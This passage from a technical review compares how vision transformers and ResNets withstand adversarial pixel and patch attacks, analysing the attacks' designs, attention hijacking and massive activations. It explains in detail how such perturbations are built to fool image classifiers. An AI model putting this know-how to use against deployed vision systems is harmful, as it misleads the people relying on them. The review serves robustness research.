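The two studies let the attacker change almost the same number of scattered pixels. With 256 pixels, Joshi and colleagues found that two of their three ResNets did better than most of the ViTs. With 251, Fu and colleagues found the ViT ahead. The ViT scores hardly differ, at 4.7% for Joshi and colleagues' DeiT and 3.6% for Fu and colleagues' DeiT-S. The disagreement comes from ResNet-50, which scored 14.0% in Joshi and colleagues' study and 0.2% in Fu and colleagues' study.

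One possible cause is how the attacks choose pixels. Joshi and colleagues ranked the pixels once, by their gradients on the clean image, while a learned mask can replace a poor choice during the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested 17 models and found that the top of the gradient ranking is unreliable on robust ImageNet models. Its attack therefore adds some randomness when it picks new pixels. Gradients still help. On XCiT, a transformer variant, an attack limited to 50 pixels failed on 30.5% of images when guided by gradients and on 40.3% when it searched at random.

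*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by running several attacks on the same two models, a ResNet152 and a ViT-S/16. It compares a new attack, ATOS, with older ones on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models classified correctly. These attacks have no fixed budget and search for the fewest changes that produce a wrong label, so a higher count means a more robust model.

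| Attack | Pixels changed in ResNet152's images | Pixels changed in ViT-S/16's images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-L0 | 393 | 170 |
| GSA-SCAD | 503 | 142 |
| ATOS, minimising colour values | 131 | 283 |
| ATOS, minimising pixels | 98 | 211 |

The ViT looks weaker under the two older attacks, while the ResNet looks weaker under both versions of ATOS. Since the models are the same, the choice of attack alone can reverse the ranking. PGD-L0 first finds an adversarial example that changes many pixels, then keeps those with the largest changes. Like ranking pixels on the clean image, this leaves little room to correct the choice later. But GSA-SCAD removes changes gradually, much as ATOS does, and the ResNet still looks more robust under it, so flexibility in choosing pixels doesn't fully explain the reversal.

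The lowest counts, 98 pixels for ResNet152 and 142 for ViT-S/16, are the best available estimates of what an attacker needs. They rank the two models in the same order that Fu and colleagues found. ViT-S/16's lead is uncertain because the paper reports averages without their spread and the models differ in size and training.

Model weights are the other possible explanation. In its larger 2023 test, Joshi's group kept the fixed gradient ranking, but the 224-pixel ViT overtook ResNet-50 and still trailed ResNet-101. Nobody has reported a learned-mask attack on models with the weights from either of the group's tests. Such an attack would show how much of ResNet-101's lead remains when the pixels are chosen better.

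A poor choice of pixels can also make scattered changes look much less harmful than they can be. *CaptionFool* (2026) applied both kinds of Patch-Fool attack to a ViT-based image-captioning model, using one perturbation for all images. Changing seven whole patches, 1.2% of the image, reliably produced the attacker's caption. The scattered attack had to change 25–35% of the pixels for similar success. But it could have chosen the pixels in those same seven patches, so the larger figure is not evidence that ViTs resist scattered changes.

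### How ATOS groups its changes

ATOS minimises a sum of three terms: the loss for a chosen wrong label, a penalty on the number of changed groups, and a penalty on the largest changes, which the attacker can leave out. A group can be one colour value, one pixel or a square window. The penalty on groups is

Σ_b (1 − exp(−‖δ_b‖²/2σ²))

where δ_b contains the changes in group b. An untouched group adds nothing. As σ approaches zero, a group with even one changed value adds almost 1, so the sum counts the changed groups. The count has no useful gradient, so ATOS starts with a large σ, for which the penalty is a smooth measure of total size, and lowers σ in stages. If the attack fails, it gives more weight to the wrong label and starts again.

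For grouped attacks on ImageNet, the windows are 16 × 16 pixels and start at every second pixel, so a pixel away from the border belongs to 8 × 8 = 64 windows. Changing a second pixel next to the first mostly affects windows that already contain a change, while changing a distant pixel affects as many as 64 more. The penalty therefore favors changes that are close together without fixing their location in advance.

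Heshmati and colleagues report that their perturbations on the ViT follow its patch grid, even when the attack minimises single pixels rather than windows. They illustrate this with one photograph of a chickadee and do not measure how often it occurs. The attack's objective does not refer to the grid, so if the pattern holds generally, it comes from the model's gradients.

The grouped attacks do not rank the two models consistently. When any wrong label counted as a success, ATOS changed an average of 666 pixels for the ResNet and 860 for the ViT. GSE, an older method, changed 558 for the ResNet and 374 for the ViT, although it failed on 1.6% of the ResNet's images. The ViT's ATOS figures are also doubtful, because the table lists the same number of changed groups as changed pixels in both this test and a harder one, even though the paper counts groups with overlapping windows.

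### Two opposite results for faint changes

Gu and colleagues also limited the changes within one patch to 8/255 and still found the ViTs less robust. Their text gives fooling rates of 11.2% for DeiT-tiny and 2.9% for ResNet18. The appendix lists 3.1% for ResNet18 and 2.9% for ResNet50, so the 2.9% in the text may be the ResNet50 figure. Under Mild Patch-Fool at the same limit, however, the DeiTs are much more robust. The table shows the Mild Patch-Fool results as approximate fooling rates, converted from robust accuracies.

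| Model | Gu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues, converted |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 11.2% | 20% |
| ResNet18 | 3.1% | 37% |
| DeiT-small | 4.1% | 16% |
| ResNet50 | 2.9% | 33% |

The same conflict appears with four patches. Gu and colleagues applied faint changes to a 32 × 32 square, which covers four patches, and fooled DeiT-small on 38.7% of images and ResNet50 on 20.9%. Mild Patch-Fool with four patches fooled DeiT-small on about 64% of images and ResNet50 on about 80%.

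Fu and colleagues' attack was more successful on every model, but by a far greater margin on the ResNets. Differences in training could explain that larger margin. Gu and colleagues trained their ResNets with DeiT's recipe, while Fu and colleagues used official weights trained with a lighter one. Heavy augmentation may protect a ResNet against faint changes, as it did against Bai and colleagues' textured patches. Other details of a model's set-up matter. In a small test on CIFAR10, Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter, and a patch attack fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation raised the attack's success rate to 71.1%, with almost no effect on clean accuracy.

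But the choice of patch may matter as much. For a faint change, the most that the loss can rise is approximately

ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where the sum runs over the values in the patch. Fu and colleagues' saliency score is the average of the same |gᵢ|, so the patch with the highest saliency is the one where a faint change should do the most damage. They used this rule on the ResNets and chose patches by attention on the DeiTs. For unlimited changes, attention was the better guide to a DeiT's weak patches. For faint ones, the formula gives no reason to expect that, and the attack on the DeiTs may have been the weaker of the two. Gu and colleagues' attack has no such selection step for either design.

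Two earlier results favour this second explanation. When the changes were unlimited and Fu and colleagues chose positions at random, the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 was almost the same in both studies, even though the ResNets were trained differently. When Joshi and colleagues chose patches by gradient for every model and allowed changes of one grey level, the 224-pixel ViTs and the ordinary ResNets were about equally robust to an attack on one patch.

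Even so, patch choice alone probably doesn't explain the twelvefold difference in ResNet18's fooling rate. In Gu and colleagues' position map for unlimited changes, ResNet18's rates differed only threefold between the corners and the centre, so training probably contributes as well. To separate the two effects, someone would have to attack ResNets trained both ways at 8/255, using gradients to choose the patch for every model. Until then, the claim that ViTs are stronger against faint changes to one patch is based on a comparison that favoured ViTs.

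### Limits on both, and on the total change

ATOS can also limit the size of the changes while minimising their number, a case that Fu and colleagues left out. With the largest change in an image averaging about five grey levels, it altered 739 pixels to fool ResNet152 and 459 to fool ViT-S/16. PGD-L0 and GSA-SCAD, run under a similar limit, also needed fewer pixels for the ViT, so the ranking was the same under all three attacks. The ViT had been the more robust model against ATOS when strength was unlimited, so lowering the strength reversed the ranking and made the ViT the weaker model. This is the opposite of the effect seen with Mild Patch-Fool, which perturbs whole patches. The attacks could place these pixels anywhere, and the paper does not report how many fell in each image patch, so they may have been concentrated in a few patches.

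An L1 budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. A budget of 20 lets an attacker turn 20 values from black to white or shift 5,100 values by one grey level. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three attacks with this budget on ImageNet models and measured the share of correctly classified images that each attack made the models misclassify.

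| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| SLIDE | 86.3% | 71.1% |
| FMN-L1 | 89.7% | 76.0% |

The ViT is more robust under all three attacks, but APGD-L1 exaggerates its lead. When Shirian and colleagues also capped each change at 32/255, APGD-L1 fooled the ViT on 78.75% of images, more than without the cap. Since the cap only removes options from the attacker, the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. A similar cap on ResNet-50, tested on 700 images, raised the attack's success rate from 88.7% to 92.7%. With the caps, the ViT's lead falls from about 25 percentage points to about 14. Part of the remaining lead may be due to size, since ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

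Within a fixed L1 budget, tighter caps on individual changes did not alter the ranking, perhaps because the attacker could spread the same total over more values. For each attack, Shirian and colleagues found the smallest cap that preserved at least 95% of its original success, which was between 4/255 and 16/255 on these two models. The ViT still led by 15 to 18 points at those caps.

The L1 and L2 measures belong to a family, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), in which a smaller p favours a few large changes over many small ones. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 on five CNNs and four transformers, using four datasets of small objects, flowers and traffic signs. The p that best balanced sparse and smooth perturbations was about 1.3 for the CNNs and usually between 1.4 and 1.5 for the transformers,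 although one Swin model matched the CNNs.

With p near 1, the attacks on ViTs changed a large share of the pixels, which Duhme and colleagues take as a sign that ViTs resist sparse attacks. This is hard to confirm because they set the attack budget separately for each model, so that accuracy always fell to a third of its clean value. A model that needs a larger budget may show more changed pixels for that reason alone. The budget each model needed would measure its robustness more directly than the number of pixels changed.

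## Whether attention is the cause of the weakness to patches

Altering one image patch adversarially fools DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet50, even when both models are trained the same way. Gu and colleagues attribute this weakness to attention. They also credit attention for DeiT's greater robustness when the patch contains ordinary damage, such as blur or noise, instead of optimised pixels. Their experiments establish both differences, but the evidence that attention causes them is more mixed.

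### Ordinary damage and optimised damage

In the larger of the two matched pairs, DeiT-small classifies 79.9% of clean images correctly and ResNet50 classifies 78.8%. In the smaller pair, DeiT-tiny classifies 72.2% correctly and ResNet18 classifies 69.4%, although ResNet18 has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-tiny.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary damage by severely corrupting random patches in 10,000 images that both models in a pair had classified correctly. They gave both models the same corrupted images. The table shows the fooling rates, in percent, for these corrupted patches and for adversarial patches.

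| Model | 32 damaged | 96 damaged | 160 damaged | All 196 damaged | 1 adversarial | 2 adversarial | 3 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |

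A single optimised patch harms DeiT-small more than severe ordinary damage to the whole image does, while ResNet50 is harmed more by the ordinary damage. DeiT-small was also easier to push towards a specific wrong label, with a single patch succeeding on 24.9% of images, compared with 7.4% for ResNet50.

DeiT's advantage over ResNet against ordinary damage is largest when part of the image is intact. DeiT-small is 21 percentage points ahead of ResNet50 with 160 damaged patches, but only 11 points ahead with all 196. For the smaller pair, the lead drops from 21 points to 5. One would expect this if DeiT relies on the undamaged patches, since none remain when all 196 are damaged.

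The patch grid is another possible explanation. Each damaged square matched one of DeiT's image patches exactly, so the sharp borders between clean and damaged areas cut through the areas that ResNet's filters cover but not through DeiT's tokens. Damaging the whole image removes these borders, which could also shrink DeiT's lead. DeiT stayed ahead when Gu and colleagues used damaged squares of 32 × 32 pixels, but those squares were also aligned with the grid.

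Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, compared models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark whose images are corrupted over their whole area. They trained a ViT-S and an improved ResNet-50 with DeiT's recipe, and the ViT scored 58.0% against the ResNet's 52.1%. But ConvNeXt-T, a CNN with no attention, scored 59.1%. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher than the ViT's, and both models kept about 72% of their clean accuracy on the corrupted images. A network can therefore resist this kind of damage without attention. ConvNeXt was not tested on partly damaged images, where DeiT's lead over ResNet is widest, so attention may still matter more there.

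One of the improvements to the ResNet was squeeze-and-excite, a module that strengthens or weakens each channel depending on the image. Adding it raised the ResNet's score from 43.9% to 50.1%, which suggests that adapting weights to the image helps even without comparing different parts of the image. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 50.6% for a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy and doesn't mention the module.

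### How attention could produce both results

Consider one attention head and the output it computes for one token. Let a be the weight on the attacked patch, v that patch's value vector, and c the weighted average of all the other tokens' values. Then

output = (1 − a)·c + a·v

When all scores are equal, the attention weight a is only about 0.5%, so even a large change in the value v barely moves the output. If an attacker raises a to 50%, the same change in v has a hundred times the effect. *STRAP-ViT* calls this "attention hijack".

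Ordinary damage, such as blur or noise, could have the opposite effect. If the damaged patch's key matches the other tokens' queries poorly, a falls towards zero and the output approaches c, which depends only on the other patches. A ResNet has no weight that adjusts in this way, because it applies the same filters to damaged and clean areas.

Zhou and colleagues give another reason why attention might suppress ordinary noise. A token attends most to tokens similar to itself, so attention averages over groups of similar image patches, and independent errors within a group partly cancel. When they fed random noise into ViT-S, the noise's effect on the features shrank from block to block, and by more than it did in ResNet-50. Averaging would give little protection against an optimised adversarial patch, because the patch is not independent noise.

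All of this makes attention a plausible cause of the weakness. It is the actual cause only if successful attacks raise a and that rise changes the label. The attacker also controls v, and might fool the model by changing what the patch contributes without increasing its weight. To separate the two routes, one could run the attacked image through the model with every attention weight fixed at its value for the clean image, and check whether the label still changes. Gu and colleagues do not report this experiment. They rely mainly on maps of what the models respond to and on comparisons with other architectures.

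### Gradient maps and attention rollout

A gradient map shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect a class's score. Gu and colleagues computed these maps for attacked images and measured the share of the total gradient inside the adversarial patch. For the true class, this share was 1.98% on DeiT-small and 0.42% on ResNet50. The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so its pixels had about four times the average gradient on DeiT-small and slightly less than the average on ResNet50. The largest gradient lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50.

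Vision transformers and convolutional networks clearly respond differently to patches, but about 98% of DeiT-small's gradient lies outside the patch, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the attention explanation. In their mathematical description of an attack, Gu and colleagues assume that the attention weight on the attacked patch is close to 1 and all other weights are close to 0, but they do not report measured weights that would support this.

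A gradient depends on the values and every later layer as well as the attention weights, so it does not measure attention alone. Gradient share also does not track vulnerability within either model family. The larger model has the higher share in both (1.98% for DeiT-small against 1.04% for DeiT-tiny, and 0.42% for ResNet50 against 0.24% for ResNet18), but the attack fools the smaller model more often.

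Attention rollout examines the mechanism more directly by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each input patch contributes to the class token. In the example images, rollout on DeiT highlights the adversarial patches and gives low weight to ordinary damaged patches on the main object. Damage in the background draws a little attention, but most stays on the object. However, rollout uses only the attention weights, not the values they multiply.

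Attention rollout does not work on a ResNet, so Gu and colleagues averaged the ResNet's feature maps instead. These averages looked nearly the same with and without damaged patches. However, this comparison uses a different method for each model, and they acknowledge that they had no fair tool for this case.

The maps are correlational evidence, because a patch that has changed a model's answer is likely to stand out in any map of what influenced that answer, whatever mechanism the attack used.

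### Models with patches but no attention, and with local attention

MLP-Mixer has patches but no attention, so it should share the weakness if the patch grid alone causes it. Gu and colleagues trained a Mixer-base under the same set-up as their other models, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, almost the same rate as for ResNet50 and about half the rate for DeiT-small.

This is better evidence than the maps because it compares models with and without attention. But the models also differ in other ways, including size. Mixer-base has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-small, and size affects robustness. DeiT-base withstood the one-patch attacks of Fu and colleagues much better than DeiT-small did. A DeiT of similar size would be a fairer comparison for Mixer-base.

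DeiT also differs from ResNet, Mixer and Swin in how it computes the label. It uses the class token alone, while the others average their final features over all positions, which gives each position equal weight at that step. Part of DeiT's weakness might therefore come from the class token rather than from attention between image patches. Training a DeiT that averages its tokens instead would test this.

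Joshi and colleagues' results only partly support the Mixer comparison. Mixer did better than the 224-pixel ViTs when the attacker could rewrite one patch, but no better than DeiT against faint changes to five patches. Differences in training may partly explain this. Even so, a model that uses patches but not attention can evidently be fragile too.

Gu and colleagues found that Swin, which uses local attention windows, was as robust to adversarial patches as the CNNs. They suggest that one patch cannot dominate attention that never spans the whole image. LeViT, which puts convolutional layers before its attention blocks, fell between the CNNs and the ViTs in robustness.

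Swin's design makes the suggestion reasonable. Swin-T's windows are 7 × 7 tokens. In its first layers a token covers 4 × 4 pixels, so a window covers 28 × 28 pixels, or 1/64 of a 224 × 224 image. The model merges neighbouring tokens in deeper layers, but a window covers the whole image only in the last two of its twelve attention layers. In DeiT, every other token can attend to a patch in all twelve layers.

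Under dense attacks, the order reverses and Swin is less robust than DeiT. With PGD at ε = 0.001, Fu and colleagues measured accuracies of 47.2% for Swin-B and 52.2% for DeiT-B, and the gap between Swin-T and DeiT-S was about three times as wide. Under their weakest PGD attack, Shao and colleagues measured 33.5% for Swin-T and 36.8% for DeiT-T, although Swin-T has more than five times as many parameters. They too attribute Swin's weakness to its local windows.

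*PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, argues that a smaller perturbation is enough to mislead an attention layer when each token attends to only a few others. To test this, the researchers sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely a ViT spread its attention, and found that PGD did less damage in the groups with wider attention. The groups contained different scans, which may have been easier or harder for other reasons, so this result is correlational.

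Swin is thus less robust than DeiT to faint changes across the whole image, but more robust to strong changes in one place. The reach of attention could explain this pattern, since averaging over many tokens dilutes faint noise but also lets one strong patch influence every token. A general difference in quality between the two models could not explain it. Swin's smaller tokens, merging steps and final averaging could also contribute, and Gu and colleagues did not vary these one at a time.

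### Normalisation

Features unrelated to attention can change a model's weakness to patches just as much. The supplement to Gu and colleagues' *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?* gives the full results of their CIFAR10 test on ResNet18, including those for group normalisation alone, a technique that rescales the outputs of a set of channels.

| Technique added | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate |
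|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.4% | 35.9% |
| Weight standardisation | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Group normalisation | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Both | 93.8% | 71.1% |

The two together raise the fooling rate by 35 points, slightly more than the difference between ResNet50 and DeiT-small on ImageNet, though the gaps are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ. By comparison, enlarging the input from 32 to 48 or 64 pixels changed the fooling rate by at most 6 points.

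Gu and colleagues do not explain the effect. Group normalisation computes its mean and spread over the whole image, so extreme values in one patch can alter the signal everywhere else. The usual batch normalisation uses fixed statistics at test time, so a patch cannot alter the rest of the signal in this way. This difference may partly explain the effect, but it would not account for the role of weight standardisation, which changes only the filters.

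Big Transfer models use both techniques and ordinary ResNets use neither, so even two CNNs may differ in robustness for this reason. The matched comparison used an identical training recipe, which removes differences in data and augmentation, but the ResNets still had batch normalisation and ReLU, while the DeiTs had layer normalisation and GELU. Under the dense attacks of Bai and colleagues, replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to bring an adversarially trained ResNet-50 level with DeiT-S. The matched comparison is therefore good evidence that the architectures differ in robustness, but weaker evidence about which part is responsible.

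### Position and alignment

The supplement also gives the fooling rate at each of the 196 patch positions for the larger pair of models. On ResNet50, the rate averages 15% in the four corners and 42% at the four central positions, with a maximum of 48%. On DeiT-small, it averages 66% in the corners and about 72% at the centre. DeiT-small's rate is above ResNet50's maximum at all but seven positions.

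Gu and colleagues attribute the ResNet's weakness at the image centre to its architecture, but their results on control images suggest that the position of the main object matters too. When that object was in a corner, ResNet18's fooling rate averaged 40% for patches in the corners and 56% for patches at the centre, varying much less with patch position than on ordinary images. Along one edge the rate reached 61%, close to the highest at any position. On images with a centred object, DeiT-tiny was vulnerable at every patch position, with fooling rates between 61% and 83%.

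DeiT's even profile is consistent with attention being the cause, because attention lets any patch influence any other at any distance. But Mixer's fixed weights also connect every patch to every other, and Gu and colleagues show no such map for Mixer.

They next took finished adversarial patches and moved them without optimising them again. The table gives the fooling rates in percent after the move.

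| Shift | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |
| 16 pixels in both directions | 0.35 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 21.23 |

Shifting the adversarial patch by 16 pixels moves it exactly onto the next image patch. The same 768 numbers are then multiplied by the same learned matrix, so the new token differs from the old one only in its position vector. After a shift of one pixel, most of the pattern is still inside the original image patch, but every number is multiplied by a different weight, so the sum is no longer the one the attack was tuned to produce.

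Gu and colleagues' description of the aligned patches as "highly effective" after the shift fits DeiT-tiny but not DeiT-small, whose fooling rate drops from 61.5% to 8.4%. Larger patches keep more of their effect. A 112 × 112 pixel adversarial patch still fooled DeiT-small on 34.5% of images after a 16-pixel shift, compared with 5.3% after a 4-pixel shift.

Moving the patch by 32 pixels makes the attack on the ResNets fail almost every time, even though the filters respond to the inside of the patch much as before. ResNet50 shrinks a 224-pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, so this shift moves a pattern by exactly one position on the final grid. Adversarial patches for a ResNet seem to depend on what surrounds them, whereas those for a DeiT keep part of their effect when moved. A token that attracts attention wherever it sits would explain the DeiT result, but so would a token whose content points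 strongly to a wrong class.

The effect of aligning the attack with the model's patch grid is evidence about the grid more than about attention. Placing the attack at random locations lowered DeiT-small's fooling rate from 61.5% to 47.9%. ResNet50 has no patch grid, and if its fooling rate stays near 30.6% at random locations, alignment accounts for about 14 of the 31 percentage points between the two models, and the other 17 must have another explanation.

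### Changes to attention or to the attack

Gu and colleagues' most direct evidence is that flattening a ViT's attention weights made adversarial patches less effective and only slightly reduced clean accuracy. Because this changes the mechanism itself, it is better evidence of a cause than any of the maps. It supports the claim that sharply concentrated attention contributes to the weakness, but does not show how much of the gap between ViT and ResNet this concentration explains.

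Joshi's group also changed attention itself by varying the window shift in Swin. The pattern of attention evidently matters within that design, although all of those models already used local attention.

Fu and colleagues changed the attack instead of the model. Adding a loss that draws attention to the patch lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy by only about 3 points. Drawing attention to the patch may contribute little to the attack's success, or the classification loss alone may already draw most of the attention the attack needs. Measuring attention to the patch with and without the extra loss would distinguish these explanations.

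### High-norm tokens and massive activations

A token can come to dominate attention when its vector grows much longer than the rest. In many ViTs, this happens to a few tokens, usually in plain areas of background, and the class token then attends to them strongly. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied these high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, a ViT trained on images and their captions. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at the affected positions, and that the class token's strong attention appeared immediately afterwards.

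They then copied each such neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the class token's attention both moved to the new position. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. This is causal evidence that a few neurons can determine where a ViT attends.

High attention to a patch does not guarantee that its content influences the output. A misleading word written on an object can fool CLIP models. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the written text, the share of successful attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text. The affected tokens lose the content of their own patches, so attention to them does not pass on the misleading word. In the formula above, a is high but v no longer describes the patch. An adversarial patch that exploited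 the same neurons would need to gain attention weight and still pass on harmful content.

Jiang and colleagues did not test optimised patches, so it is unknown whether these activate the same neurons. Testing this would require a carefully chosen definition of "high-norm". Jiang and colleagues used a fixed length cutoff for OpenCLIP, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of tokens in each model as high-norm. The percentage rule labels the same share of tokens in every model, so it could not show that one model has more outliers than another.

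In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) suspected that adversarial attacks exploit massive activations, which are single numbers in a token's vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. They compared the largest activation in each layer for one image before and after a dense PGD attack. The attack greatly reduced the massive activations in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but slightly increased them in DeiT-III, mostly in the last few layers.

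Pulfer and colleagues also trained ten extra tokens to append to the input, so that the features of an attacked image stay close to those of the clean one. With these tokens, DINOv2's massive activations returned to normal, and the large version's accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 62.9%. The attacker did not know about the tokens. The small version has no massive activations, yet its accuracy also rose, from 0% to 31.9%, so restoring these activations cannot be the whole reason the tokens work. A comparison based on one image also does not establish whether the attack succeeds because the activations change.

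*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the link by setting the four largest activations in a small ViT to zero and measuring the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. The share fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 38.8%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 128 images, but even with a sample that small, the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Zeroing the large activations also cut clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so some of the instability may come from general damage to the model.

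These results suggest that massive activations protect a model rather than weaken it. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them emerging together with robustness in a ResNet18, so their presence alone cannot explain why ViTs and CNNs differ. In the ViT whose tokens the group examined, the massive activations were in the class token, which an adversarial patch can affect only through attention.

Their theory explains the protective effect geometrically. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and an input x lies at distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from that boundary. One very large entry in x usually increases this distance, so a small perturbation is less likely to switch the neuron. The proof leaves out attention and normalisation layers. It also covers only small perturbations, whereas an attacker who rewrites a whole image patch can move that patch's token a long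 way.

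## Why ordinary gradient attacks can overstate robustness

An attacker who changes one image patch can put harmful content into the patch's value vector, or change its key so that other tokens attend to it more. In 2022 Lovisotto and colleagues argued that ordinary gradient attacks such as PGD work almost entirely through the values, so the robust accuracies measured with them are too high. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss that acts directly on attention. It lowered the accuracy of several ViTs to nearly zero, although a simpler improvement to PGD accounts for much of that drop.

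### Two paths for the gradient

Let X be the matrix of tokens entering an attention head, A(X) the head's attention weights and W_V its value matrix. The head computes A(X)·X·W_V. Since X appears twice, the product rule gives the gradient two terms:

∇output = [(∇A(X))·X + A(X)·1]·W_V

Here 1 is a matrix of ones. The term with ∇A(X) describes the effect of changing the attention weights, and the other term describes the effect of changing the values while the weights stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues divided the weight term by the value term, entry by entry, and took the median over tokens and heads. The table gives averages over 100 images.

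| Layer | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 0.428 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.249 | 0.212 | 0.104 |

In the first eight layers, the weight term is typically about a twentieth the size of the value term. The weight term is larger in the last few layers, but the gradient must pass back through the early layers to reach the pixels.

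PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so the larger term usually determines whether a pixel gets brighter or darker. If the value term for a pixel is +1 and the weight term is −0.05, the sum is +0.95 and PGD brightens the pixel, as it would if the attention weights were constants.

A single token's output shows where the two terms come from. Let a be the attention weight on the attacked patch, v the patch's value, c the average of the other values and z the patch's score before softmax. For small changes, with the other tokens held fixed,

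change in output ≈ a·Δv + a(1 − a)(v − c)·Δz

The factor 1 − a nearly removes the weight term when the patch already holds most of the attention. When the patch holds very little, both terms shrink together. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the imbalance to softmax, but this calculation suggests softmax is only part of the reason, because the ratio of the two terms also depends on how far v lies from c and how strongly the score responds to the pixels.

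### A worked example with 197 keys

Suppose an image gives 197 keys and a query scores 196 of them equally. If the patch's key leads the others by z, its share of the attention is

a = eᶻ / (eᶻ + 196)

For a share a of 99%, eᶻ must equal 99 × 196 = 19,404, so the lead z must be ln(19,404) ≈ 9.9. As the score rises, the share grows at a rate of a(1 − a), the slope of softmax.

| Lead over the other keys | Share of attention | Slope |
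|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.003% | 0.00003 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 5.3 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 0.01 |

Maximising a patch's share of attention, as Patch-Fool's attention loss does, gives almost no gradient from a query that scores the patch five points below the rest. The share's slope with respect to the score is about 7,000 times smaller there than at a 50% share. Maximising the score directly gives a slope of 1 whatever the score is.

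Small gradients matter to PGD when the attack adds them to a much larger cross-entropy gradient, or when a few queries with steep slopes outweigh all the others. If all the gradients were small by the same factor, their signs would stay the same and PGD would be unaffected.

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives ln((N − 1)·T/(1 − T)) as the general formula for the lead a key needs to take a share T of the attention among N keys. The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys. A 384-pixel ViT has 577 tokens, almost three times as many as a 224-pixel one, but the lead needed for a 99% share rises only from 9.9 to 11.0.

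### When one key can draw every query

A lead of 9.9 is large, because dividing by √d keeps the standard deviation of scores between random queries and keys at about 1. Lovisotto and colleagues used an artificial attention layer to find out what makes such a lead easy to produce.

Each token in this layer has d random components with mean μ and variance 1. The layer multiplies a token by −w to get its query and by w to get its key. The attacker may change each component of one token by up to ε, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token's key at least 99% of their attention. The attack subtracts ε from every component of that token.

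The score between query j and key i is −w²(xⱼ·xᵢ)/√d, so subtracting ε raises the attacked key's score by an average of

w²·ε·μ·√d

All three of the conditions that Lovisotto and colleagues identified appear in this expression:

- Large projection weights (w) amplify the change. Doubling w quadruples the rise in the score.
- A high dimension (d) lets many small changes add up. The rise doubles when d is four times as large.
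- Off-centre inputs (μ) make the change work on all queries at once. If μ is zero, the average rise is zero, because the change attracts some queries and repels others.

Geometrically, a large μ (the third condition) means that the queries form one cluster and the keys another. From any key, the queries then all lie in roughly the same direction, so one move brings the key closer to all of them. In simulations, the ε needed for success fell as each quantity grew. The formula does not give that ε exactly, because larger weights also widen the random differences between the other keys' scores, and the attacked key's score has to overcome those differences too.

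Trained models appear to meet the conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, which is the most that this product can stretch any vector. In the first six layers, this value was about 1 before training and afterwards ranged from 5 to 61 in ViT-B and from 29 to 175 in DeiT-B. Their argument that inputs are off-centre is based mainly on the models' design. The normalisation layer before attention has a learned shift, and many implementations add learned biases to the queries and keys.

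These conditions make a takeover possible, but they don't predict which model is weaker. DeiT-B has a larger singular value than ViT-B in all six layers, yet it withstands patches better.

### The Attention-Fool losses

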